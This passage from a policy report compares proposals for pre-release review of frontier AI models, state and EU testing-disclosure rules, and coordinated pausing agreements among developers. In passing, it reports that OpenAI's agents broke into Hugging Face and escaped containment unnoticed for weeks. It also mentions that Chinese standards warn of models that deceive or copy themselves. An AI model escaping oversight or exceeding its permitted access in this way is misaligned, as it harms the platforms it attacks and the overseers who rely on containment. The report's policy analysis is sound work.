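| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations; licensed assessors only for the largest developers | Licensed private assessors | No testing period; a report at least every six months | No | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
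| Sexton (Third Way) | Frontier models released in the US | CAISI or licensed private assessors | No number | Yes | Left open | Not specified |

### Which releases would have to wait

OpenAI's plan would require developers to hold back their most capable models until CAISI had evaluated them, but only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Third Way wants someone to decide before launch whether a model is safe to release. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before going on the US market.

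Anthropic's framework ties outside review to the calendar rather than to each release. A developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review the latest one. A developer that published reports in January and July could launch a much more capable model in March. It would have to issue a system card for the new model, but the evaluator's published review might not cover that model until the summer. The agency's main remedy for a violation would be to block the developer from releasing further models until it had corrected the violation. The agency could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases.

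Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but the framework offers several ways of doing so and lets policymakers begin with a lighter version. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* attributes a stronger proposal to Amodei, for an agency that could block a release immediately, "from Day 1".

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to delay a release for review either. A developer must publish its test results before or at the same time as it releases a new model. The largest developers must also hire a licensed assessor, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. Commerce officials could order an extra assessment after a major change to a model, but the developer could release the changed model in the meantime. Sexton correctly objects that the bill never requires anyone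 to decide before launch whether to block a model.

Even the periodic assessments would start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If Commerce used all its time and granted a suitable licence the next day, a developer could wait about 18 months after enactment to hire an assessor.

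### "Sufficient" time, deadlines and the missing minimum

Anthropic's framework lists four violations that could trigger action by the agency, including that the independent evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" for a proper evaluation. Evaluators would be largely free to publish concerns about how a developer treated them, so one that got only five days could complain publicly and give the agency evidence.

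Apollo had too little time to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch. If Anthropic's proposed rule had applied and Apollo had been the only evaluator, the agency could have found the company in violation. But the framework requires only one qualified evaluator, so Anthropic could have complied by giving another one enough time.

A requirement for "sufficient" testing time adapts to the difficulty of the work, which a fixed number of days can't do. But nobody knows in advance how many days are enough. A developer competing to release first will be tempted to guess low, and the agency will decide only afterwards whether the guess was too low. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing a default, much as the European Code does with its example of 20 business days.

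Under OpenAI's plan, if CAISI misses its statutory deadline for any reason, the developer may release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes 20 days, and CAISI can evaluate only one model at a time. If two developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes the first on day 20 and has spent only ten days on the second when its developer may release it.

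Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls automatic permission after a missed deadline the crux of the plan. Under that rule, the review would protect the public least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which in the example would need to be only ten days. CAISI could realistically miss deadlines, given its $15 million budget and its trouble keeping a director.

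OpenAI's proposed maximum would protect testing time better than the executive order's. CAISI, rather than the developer, would decide how much of the time to use, so a developer in a hurry couldn't shorten a 25-day evaluation, and its American rivals would face the same process. The proposal is vulnerable to political pressure on CAISI, since nothing would prevent it from finishing in two days.

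Hassabis's essay has developers share their models "up to 30 days before release". Kahn's Fortune article *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports this as "at least 30 days", which turns a maximum into a minimum. The length matters less once passing becomes compulsory, because a model that hasn't passed can't launch however long the review takes. But Hassabis doesn't explain whether the 30-day limit would still apply then. If it did, someone would have to decide what happens to a model if its review is unfinished on day 30, and OpenAI's answer would turn the compulsory pass into a waiting period.

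The clearest minimum suggested for a law is the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed separately from Anthropic's framework. It would delay a new model's use in research on later models, not its public release. annawang's waiting period also covers use inside the company. Charnock and colleagues give the firmest figure for outside testing before release, recommending 20 business days of access for evaluators, but theirs is a research proposal, not a bill. Lawmakers could combine such a minimum with a deadline for the reviewer to prevent a hurried developer from cutting the review short or a slow agency from prolonging it.

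### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The FRONTIER Act describes the power to block a model in more detail than the other four proposals. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An assessor that found such a risk to be imminent would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

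The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A model could therefore stay off the market for 135 days before any renewal. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

These penalties are heavy, but none depends on how long the developer tested. A company that tested for two days and published an honest report would not break any rule on testing time. In the earlier example with two developers, the bill would reduce the benefit of short testing only if testing less led to a danger that someone noticed.

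### China's review before release

China already has a compulsory review. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, from any company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

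TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and its staff check the answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. China made TC260-003 into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025.

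The process has no fixed minimum length, but it often takes months. The rules on filing algorithms give the regulator 30 working days once the documents are complete, not counting the time a company spends preparing, correcting and resubmitting its assessment. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed at the first attempt without a clear explanation, and that the whole process had taken months.

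The aims are quite different from those of the American proposals. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, such as inciting people to overthrow the state or undermining national unity. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The 2024 standard advises companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for those dangers. A model could therefore meet every numerical requirement and still be good at helping someone make weapons.

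China's system shows that a government can make companies wait and still have a fast-moving industry. Kahn reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But this is only modest evidence about mandatory review in the United States. The Chinese rules cover public services in mainland China, not a company's internal research or services it offers only abroad. Checking answers for forbidden content is also much easier than finding out whether a model can help with an unfamiliar cyberattack.

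### The case for a gate and the objections to it

A compulsory review removes much of the reward for hurrying, because every developer has to wait for the same reviewer. It can also prevent harm that fines and lawsuits can only punish afterward. Khan criticizes OpenAI's plan for relying on disclosure and later liability, because neither can undo a catastrophe. Sexton adds that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Medicines and nuclear plants are good comparisons, but cars are a weaker one because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards.

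#### Delay to useful products

Each day of review delays a model's benefits to people who could use it, and these people are harder to see than the victims of an accident. Some of them may be defending hospitals or power grids against attackers who already have good tools. Agencies also tend to become slower over time. Sexton, who supports mandatory review before release, concedes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years, and cites a sunscreen ingredient it approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

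Proponents reply that a mandatory review can have a time limit and cover few models. OpenAI would exempt later versions that fall below a threshold for re-evaluation, and Third Way would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. A fixed 30-day wait before every release also wouldn't reduce the number of models a developer can launch each year, because it can work on the next one during the review. The objection is much stronger against a review of uncertain length, which is a good reason to give the reviewer a deadline.

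#### Advantage to incumbents

Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated review requires. These companies are also among those asking for regulation. A new competitor would have to pay for all this while trying to catch up, which Khan compares to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Secret rules add to this disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its voluntary framework.

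Supporters of mandatory review usually answer concerns about its cost to new companies by saying that small ones would be exempt. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed assessors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic's proposed thresholds are lower but still exclude most start-ups. However, a small developer might build a dangerous model cheaply, and an exemption based on size would miss it. Hassabis's proposal avoids this problem by using benchmark scores, but it would cover a start-up as soon as its model scored high enough. No threshold solves both problems. Public funding for the reviews would help more, because new companies would not have to pay for them.

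#### Political abuse

A government with the power to stop a release can use it against a company it dislikes. The withdrawal of Fable during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives a concrete reason to worry about this. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that AI companies need independent standards and auditors rather than a regulator under White House control.

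The proponents answer that the government already has this power and that a statute would limit it. Anthropic suggests making the agency go to court, allowing it to act only on listed violations, and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons for a final order. The Act would also be the executive branch's only legal route for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

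The bill's protection has gaps. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaced it. Fable was off the market for 19 days, so a Secretary could repeat that episode within the 45-day limit without a judge reviewing the merits. An administration might also avoid the procedure by citing an ordinary security concern instead of a catastrophic one. Anthropic's idea of requiring a lawsuit, with a fast track for emergencies, is safer on this point.

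#### Reviewers paid by the firms they review

A body that depends on AI companies for its budget may hesitate to delay their products. Kahn lists reasons to be wary of the FINRA model. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has argued that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but did not use it in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

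Hassabis responds that the work needs expensive experts and computing power, which industry can pay for, and that federal oversight and independent board members would keep the body honest. Anthropic proposes pooled funding and the random assignment of highly rated evaluators, so that a developer couldn't choose the most lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce revoke an assessor's licence, but would also protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the threat of losing a licence would be the main check on them.

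Khan questions whether a private system is necessary. With only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, which might be quicker and easier to keep independent. This seems right for now, provided Congress pays for it. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI, which is nearly seven times its present budget but still small next to what the companies spend.

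#### Foreign and open-weight rivals

An American review requirement could slow American companies while foreign ones carried on. Judging by Kimi K3, the gap between American and foreign models is small enough for this to matter. Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate this way, because a developer abroad can publish one without selling anything in the United States. Kahn adds that a state could build a model purely for military use without needing access to the American market.

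Hassabis would apply his rule to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. The US market is valuable enough to make many foreign companies comply. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using models that lack a recognised evaluation. Neither measure would remove a published model from the internet or cover a secret military programme. Those gaps are a reason to negotiate with other governments in addition to reviewing the models most Americans use.

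### Where the proposals stand

Hassabis's idea won quick support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Altman and Musk each called it thoughtful, and even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration was considering such a body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise the body. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that industry and government could soon agree on a regulator of this kind.

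The Trump administration had not created a new AI regulator by the autumn. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. At the end of September the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry, and days later it launched a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argued that self-regulation could work, but only if the government was involved.

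The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has told developers to report incidents and is working to a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That timetable would end in late January or February 2027, depending on when it began. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the group, led by Jay Clayton, as shaping the government's relationship with developers, so it may decide whether the standards body comes back.

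Congress has moved slowly too. In June, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would give CAISI a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

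## Laws that require disclosure of testing

Three US states have passed laws that make developers publish information about their tests. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The largest developers must summarise what they assessed and what they found, but none of the laws requires developers to disclose when testing began and ended, or how long external evaluators had. The European Code of Practice comes closer, but developers give the information it requires about evaluators' time to the regulator, not the public.

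### What the state laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

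AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card with the same information is enough. The only date the developer has to include is the release date. A court might read "the extent" as including testing time, but a developer that named its evaluators and described their tests would have a good argument that it had complied.

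SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is the closest the law comes to protecting testing time. If a developer promised evaluators 20 business days in its framework and gave them five, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But developers do not have to make that promise, and they can withdraw it if they publish the changed framework and their reasons within 30 days. A developer could drop the promise on 1 June, release its model on 2 June and publish the change and its reasons on 1 July.

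Developers and their critics already disagree about how strictly developers must follow their frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A vague framework is easier to defend in such a dispute than a precise one, so the law gives developers a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

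New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires a transparency report with the same contents. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In late October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) is stricter than California's in a few places. Large developers must describe their frameworks "in detail", and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days.

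Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 according to Wilson Sonsini, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law repeats California's list but requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. This format would make it easy to compare testing dates across many releases, but the law doesn't require developers to provide those dates.

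Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, give it unredacted documents, and publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor could therefore discover that a developer had broken a promise in its framework about testing time, but would have nothing to check the schedule against if the framework contained no such promise.

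| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Model Report (EU Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Mostly from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | In use by signatories; enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| When the developer reports | By release, to the public | By release, to the public | By release, to the public | By release, to the AI Office; up to 15 business days later with permission |
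| Start and end of testing? | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluators' time? | No | No | No | Yes, on the best reading, but not necessarily dates |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None under the Code itself; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The laws will therefore have to work mainly through the information they make public.

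Congress could override all three. In June, the two House members who soon afterward introduced the FRONTIER Act released a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft reported in September would replace state laws with a federal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). SB 53 provides that it yields to federal law where the two conflict.

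### The European Model Report

Developers that signed the European Code must send the AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the EU market. This report covers far more than an American transparency report. According to Samwald and colleagues, it includes all results relevant to systemic risk, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and an explanation of how scores compare across versions of the model. The developer must also justify its decision to go ahead and attach any available reports from external evaluators.

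One item requires the developer to describe "the access and other resources provided" to its own testers and to external evaluators. Time almost certainly counts as a resource, because a later appendix lists "adequate access, information, time, and other resources" among the things evaluators must receive. The developer should therefore tell the AI Office how long the testers and evaluators had, but it doesn't have to give start and end dates, and "about four weeks" would probably be enough.

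The developer can instead have its external evaluators send this information directly to the AI Office. That would be better evidence, since an evaluator given only five days has no reason to exaggerate how long it had.

A signatory must report the exact dates when a serious incident started and ended, or the best approximation. The three state laws also provide for reporting the date of a critical safety incident. There is no comparable provision for the dates of tests, which a developer could establish much more easily.

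### Dates in recent system cards

Some developers publish dates anyway. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the days on which Apollo received its two checkpoints, so anyone who knows the launch date can calculate the most time Apollo could have had. The card does not give a total for Anthropic's own testing. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini gives only a duration for METR's work. METR gave a different figure, and start and end dates would have explained the difference.

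Evaluators sometimes report information that developers leave out. METR did so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, so voluntary reporting varies even when the developer and the evaluator are the same.

In other cases, companies published the card late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it regarded the first release as experimental. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Soon after the launch, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it had published no results at that point.

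Neither Google's explanation nor OpenAI's would work well under SB 53. The law has no exception for experimental releases, because a developer "deploys" a model as soon as it lets third parties use it for anything other than developing or evaluating it. The law classifies a model as a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and any model it was built on, regardless of whether its developer has a better one. OpenAI has not published this figure for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have covered it. Still, publishing a card three weeks after a covered release now violates California law, which is an improvement.

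### How disclosure could make short testing costlier

If a developer's reports revealed a cut in testing, business customers might delay a purchase or ask for stronger guarantees in the contract. Investors might worry about lawsuits, and a regulator might ask for an explanation. Rivals, who have the expertise to understand the change, could draw attention to it.

In the earlier illustration with two developers, short testing gains a developer 2, so publication deters it only if the expected loss from being caught exceeds 2. Suppose a developer that is caught loses 6. If there is a 25% chance that anyone finds out, the expected loss is 1.5 and short testing is still the better choice. If publication raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss is 3 and long testing is better. The two choices are equal when the chance is one in three. But if customers and regulators don't care and a developer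 that is caught loses only 1, short testing remains the better choice even if publication makes discovery certain.

Disclosure can also lower testing standards as well as raise them. A company that sees a competitor test for 40 days may feel safe taking 40 itself. If the competitor then drops to ten days without consequences, the company may decide that ten is now normal. OpenAI's framework already allows it to respond to a rival's weaker safeguards.

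False statements give a regulator something more definite to act on. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed signs for weeks that its agents had escaped. If the state proves this, OpenAI could owe civil penalties for its assurances about testing.

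There is little evidence so far that publishing safety information makes AI developers test for longer. Google and xAI published their missing model cards after public criticism, which suggests that criticism can get developers to publish documents. Anthropic disclosed that it had no assessment of Opus 4.6 from Apollo, but still released the model. Amodei's argument about recruits was not about testing time.

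Research on other industries is mixed. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that after Los Angeles restaurants had to display their hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. They attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier numbers. Diners at least saw a single letter in the window before they ordered, while a customer looking for testing time in a system card may have to search through more than a hundred pages and then guess what the figure means.

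### A hypothetical disclosure: "40 days of testing"

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a model on 12 April 2027 and reports "40 days of testing". It tested an early checkpoint for 36 days, from 1 March to 5 April, and the released model for four days, from 6 to 9 April. The reported figure is accurate, but 90% of the testing time was spent on a version that users never receive.

The 40 days also include weekends. The testers worked for 30 days, 26 with the early checkpoint and four with the released model. Four testers working eight hours a day would have spent 832 hours on the checkpoint and 128 on the released model.

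A rival reports "12 days", meaning that 20 testers spent 12 working days on the released model alone. That comes to 1,920 hours, twice the first developer's total and 15 times what the first developer spent on its released model. Ranking the two companies by days would put them in the wrong order.

A law that required only one number would encourage developers to inflate it in other ways. The first developer could have started counting when it began designing the tests, or kept a checkpoint available for weeks while hardly anyone used it. If four teams had tested for different risks over the same ten days, it could have added their time together and reported 40 days.

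A more useful disclosure would look something like this:

| | Early checkpoint | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | 1 March to 5 April, 26 working days | 6 to 9 April, 4 working days |
| External evaluator's access | 22 March to 5 April, 11 working days | 8 and 9 April, 2 working days |
| Staff hours | 832 | 128 |
| Tests run | Biology, hacking, deception | Hacking only |
| Changes afterwards | More training in programming | Safeguard filter adjusted on 12 April |

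Dates for each checkpoint show how little testing time the released model received. The evaluator's dates have to be listed separately because the evaluator started three weeks after the developer and had the released model for only two days. Readers also need the list of changes to judge how far the early results apply to the released model. Here the developer was right to repeat the hacking tests after more training in programming, but nobody tested the adjusted filter. The biology results may still hold, but the deception results are doubtful, since further training can change how a model behaves.

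Staff hours account for the size of the team but not for automation. If the rival automated half its work with no loss of quality, its hours would fall to 960 and it would appear to have halved its effort. The hours are therefore informative only alongside the list of tests. They are also more useful for comparing a developer's releases with each other than for comparing different companies. If the same tests took 900 hours in January and 100 in June, the developer should be able to explain what it automated.

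Current law discourages developers from publishing even the crude figure. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that advertised "40 days" in the circumstances above might have to defend itself in court, a risk it could avoid by publishing no figure. Requiring every developer to disclose the same fields would remove the advantage of staying silent.

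### Proposals to require dates

Researchers have already worked out parts of such a form. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Developers would report which version they tested, how it relates to the one they released, and how long the responsible teams had to consider the results before release. Neither the state laws nor most system cards cover this review time, which matters because a developer can run its tests properly and still leave nobody time to think about the results.

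Much of what the public knows about testing time comes from scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's, miclchen's list and SecureBio's reports, but these depend on information that developers and evaluators choose to release. If a developer gives its evaluators three days and forbids them to disclose this, it will be missing from the list.

New York could most easily make the dates compulsory. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would further safety and transparency, so the office could presumably ask for dates for each checkpoint without waiting for the legislature. California would need to amend its law, because SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services make new rules only to recognise equivalent federal standards for reporting incidents.

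The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier each year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The bill doesn't mention testing dates, but the state would set the minimum contents of the verifier's report, which could include them. However, the verifier would publish only a summary, up to 60 days after finishing its report, whereas a date in the transparency report would be public on the day of release.

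Developers could object that such details are commercially sensitive. All three state laws let them redact trade secrets, provided they describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can. The objection is reasonable for staff hours, from which rivals could learn how a company divides its workforce. Developers could give those figures to a regulator in confidence. The objection is much weaker for dates, because the product is already on sale when the report comes out and a competitor gains little from learning when testing began.

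## Agreements among developers not to undercut one another

Even if every developer published its testing dates, each would still have a reason to shorten its testing when a rival did. Developers could remove that reason by agreeing that none of them will gain a lead by testing less than a shared standard requires. No developers had publicly signed such an agreement by early December 2026. Several had instead written their own rules for responding if a rival released a dangerous model without proper safeguards, and some of those rules let them lower their own safeguards.

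### What an agreement would contain

An agreement of this kind needs a testing standard, a trigger, a way to check compliance, a penalty for violations and a way to withdraw. The terms in this table are invented.

| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | An external evaluator tests the release version for 20 business days | Each developer decides for itself what counts as testing |
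| Trigger | The model scores above an agreed level on set benchmarks | Developers argue about which releases the agreement covers |
| Verification | The evaluator publishes the date it received the model | A developer can claim 20 days after allowing five |
| Penalty | A developer that releases early loses a large deposit | Breaking the agreement costs nothing |
| Way out | Three months' notice, or none if an outsider releases a comparable model | Members must wait while a company that never signed overtakes them |

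Suppose developer A gives the evaluator its model on Monday 3 May 2027. The 20 business days end on Friday 28 May. A rival launches on 10 May, and A responds by releasing its own model on Monday 17 May, when the evaluator has had only ten business days. The published dates show that A broke the agreement, and A loses its deposit. The deposit will deter A only if it is worth more to A than releasing two weeks early.

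The notice period for leaving the agreement also has to be longer than the testing period. If members could leave with a week's notice, developer A could resign on 3 May and launch on 10 May without breaking any rule.

A shared testing standard is hard to get right. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. A badly chosen industry standard could have the same effect on every member. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) that companies still need scientifically valid ways to test their models, and that rules will achieve less without them.

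A single company's pledge lacks most of these parts. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its development for two weeks, partly because it judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. No rival had to pause as well, and OpenAI can rewrite the policy that called for the pause.

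Sharing test results helps other developers look for the same danger, but a company that reads a rival's alarming results can still launch its own model that day.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Alaga and Schuett worked out the best-known scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its steps. Here they are applied to three developers, A, B and C:

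1. Evaluators test the frontier models of all three for dangerous capabilities.
2. A's model fails, for example because it gives a novice too much help with a biological weapon.
3. A stops training and fine-tuning that model. It also stops developing or releasing similar models and holds back related research.
4. B and C receive notice that a model has shown the dangerous capability.
5. B and C stop developing and releasing similar models, and hold back related research too.
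6. The developers analyse the capability and put suitable safeguards in place.
7. Each developer resumes work once it reaches agreed safety thresholds.

Step 5 removes much of the penalty for finding a problem. If A had to stop alone, B and C could overtake it, so A would have a reason to avoid tests it might fail. Under the scheme all three stop, so A has time to repair its safeguards and test them again without losing its place.

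An agreement to pause when testing finds a danger does not protect the first round of testing unless the developers also agree on a standard for that round. A company that tests for three days and finds nothing does not trigger a pause, even though it may have missed the danger only because it had no time to draw out the model's full abilities.

Developers would also have to agree on what makes a model "similar". B and C can't judge this without knowing something about how A's model acquired the capability, and A may not want to tell them. A developer that has fallen behind might welcome failing a test, because it would lose little while the leaders were held back. An independent evaluator would make the scheme harder to exploit in this way, because the developer could not declare its own failure.

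### From voluntary pausing to a legal duty

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, developers make no commitment and pause only under public pressure. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a discouraging precedent, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused because, according to Felstead, none could be confident the others would follow.

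The letter is a somewhat unfair test of voluntary pausing because it asked companies to stop before any particular model had failed. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 and Anthropic's that November followed specific dangers and incidents. Companies that would ignore a general appeal may respond to a failed test, but nothing requires them to if pausing is voluntary.

A formal agreement is more dependable. The developers would sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to notify one another of failures and to pause. A company that broke the contract could be sued, but a court might take years to decide a dispute about a lead of a few weeks, so the contract would need an automatic penalty. The contract would not bind companies that refused to sign, and it might violate antitrust law.

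Alaga and Schuett's third version uses a shared auditor. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests every frontier model and tells all the developers to pause when a model fails. This makes similarity easier to judge, because the auditor can compare models without passing one company's secrets to another. But the scheme then depends heavily on one organisation's judgement and capacity. Independent evaluators already struggle to run the assessments that companies request, and an overloaded auditor would either delay every developer or cut its tests short.

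The last version is a law that requires developers to pause. It removes the antitrust problem and binds companies that would never have signed a contract, at least within the country's jurisdiction. But a legislature has to pass it. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June 2026 that one was imminent.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

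If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading project would gain more time than any testing rule could give it, because a major rival would stop competing. But the promise is very hard to apply. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It does not specify who would estimate that chance or which projects count as safety-conscious. Felstead likewise criticizes the charter for setting no fixed criteria to which OpenAI could be held.

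OpenAI would also have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and it has strong commercial reasons not to. No agreement under the clause is public. The promise covers only one situation, late in AGI development, and would not stop OpenAI from shortening its tests before an ordinary launch.

### What safety frameworks say about careless rivals

Developers' current safety frameworks deal with a more common situation, in which a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

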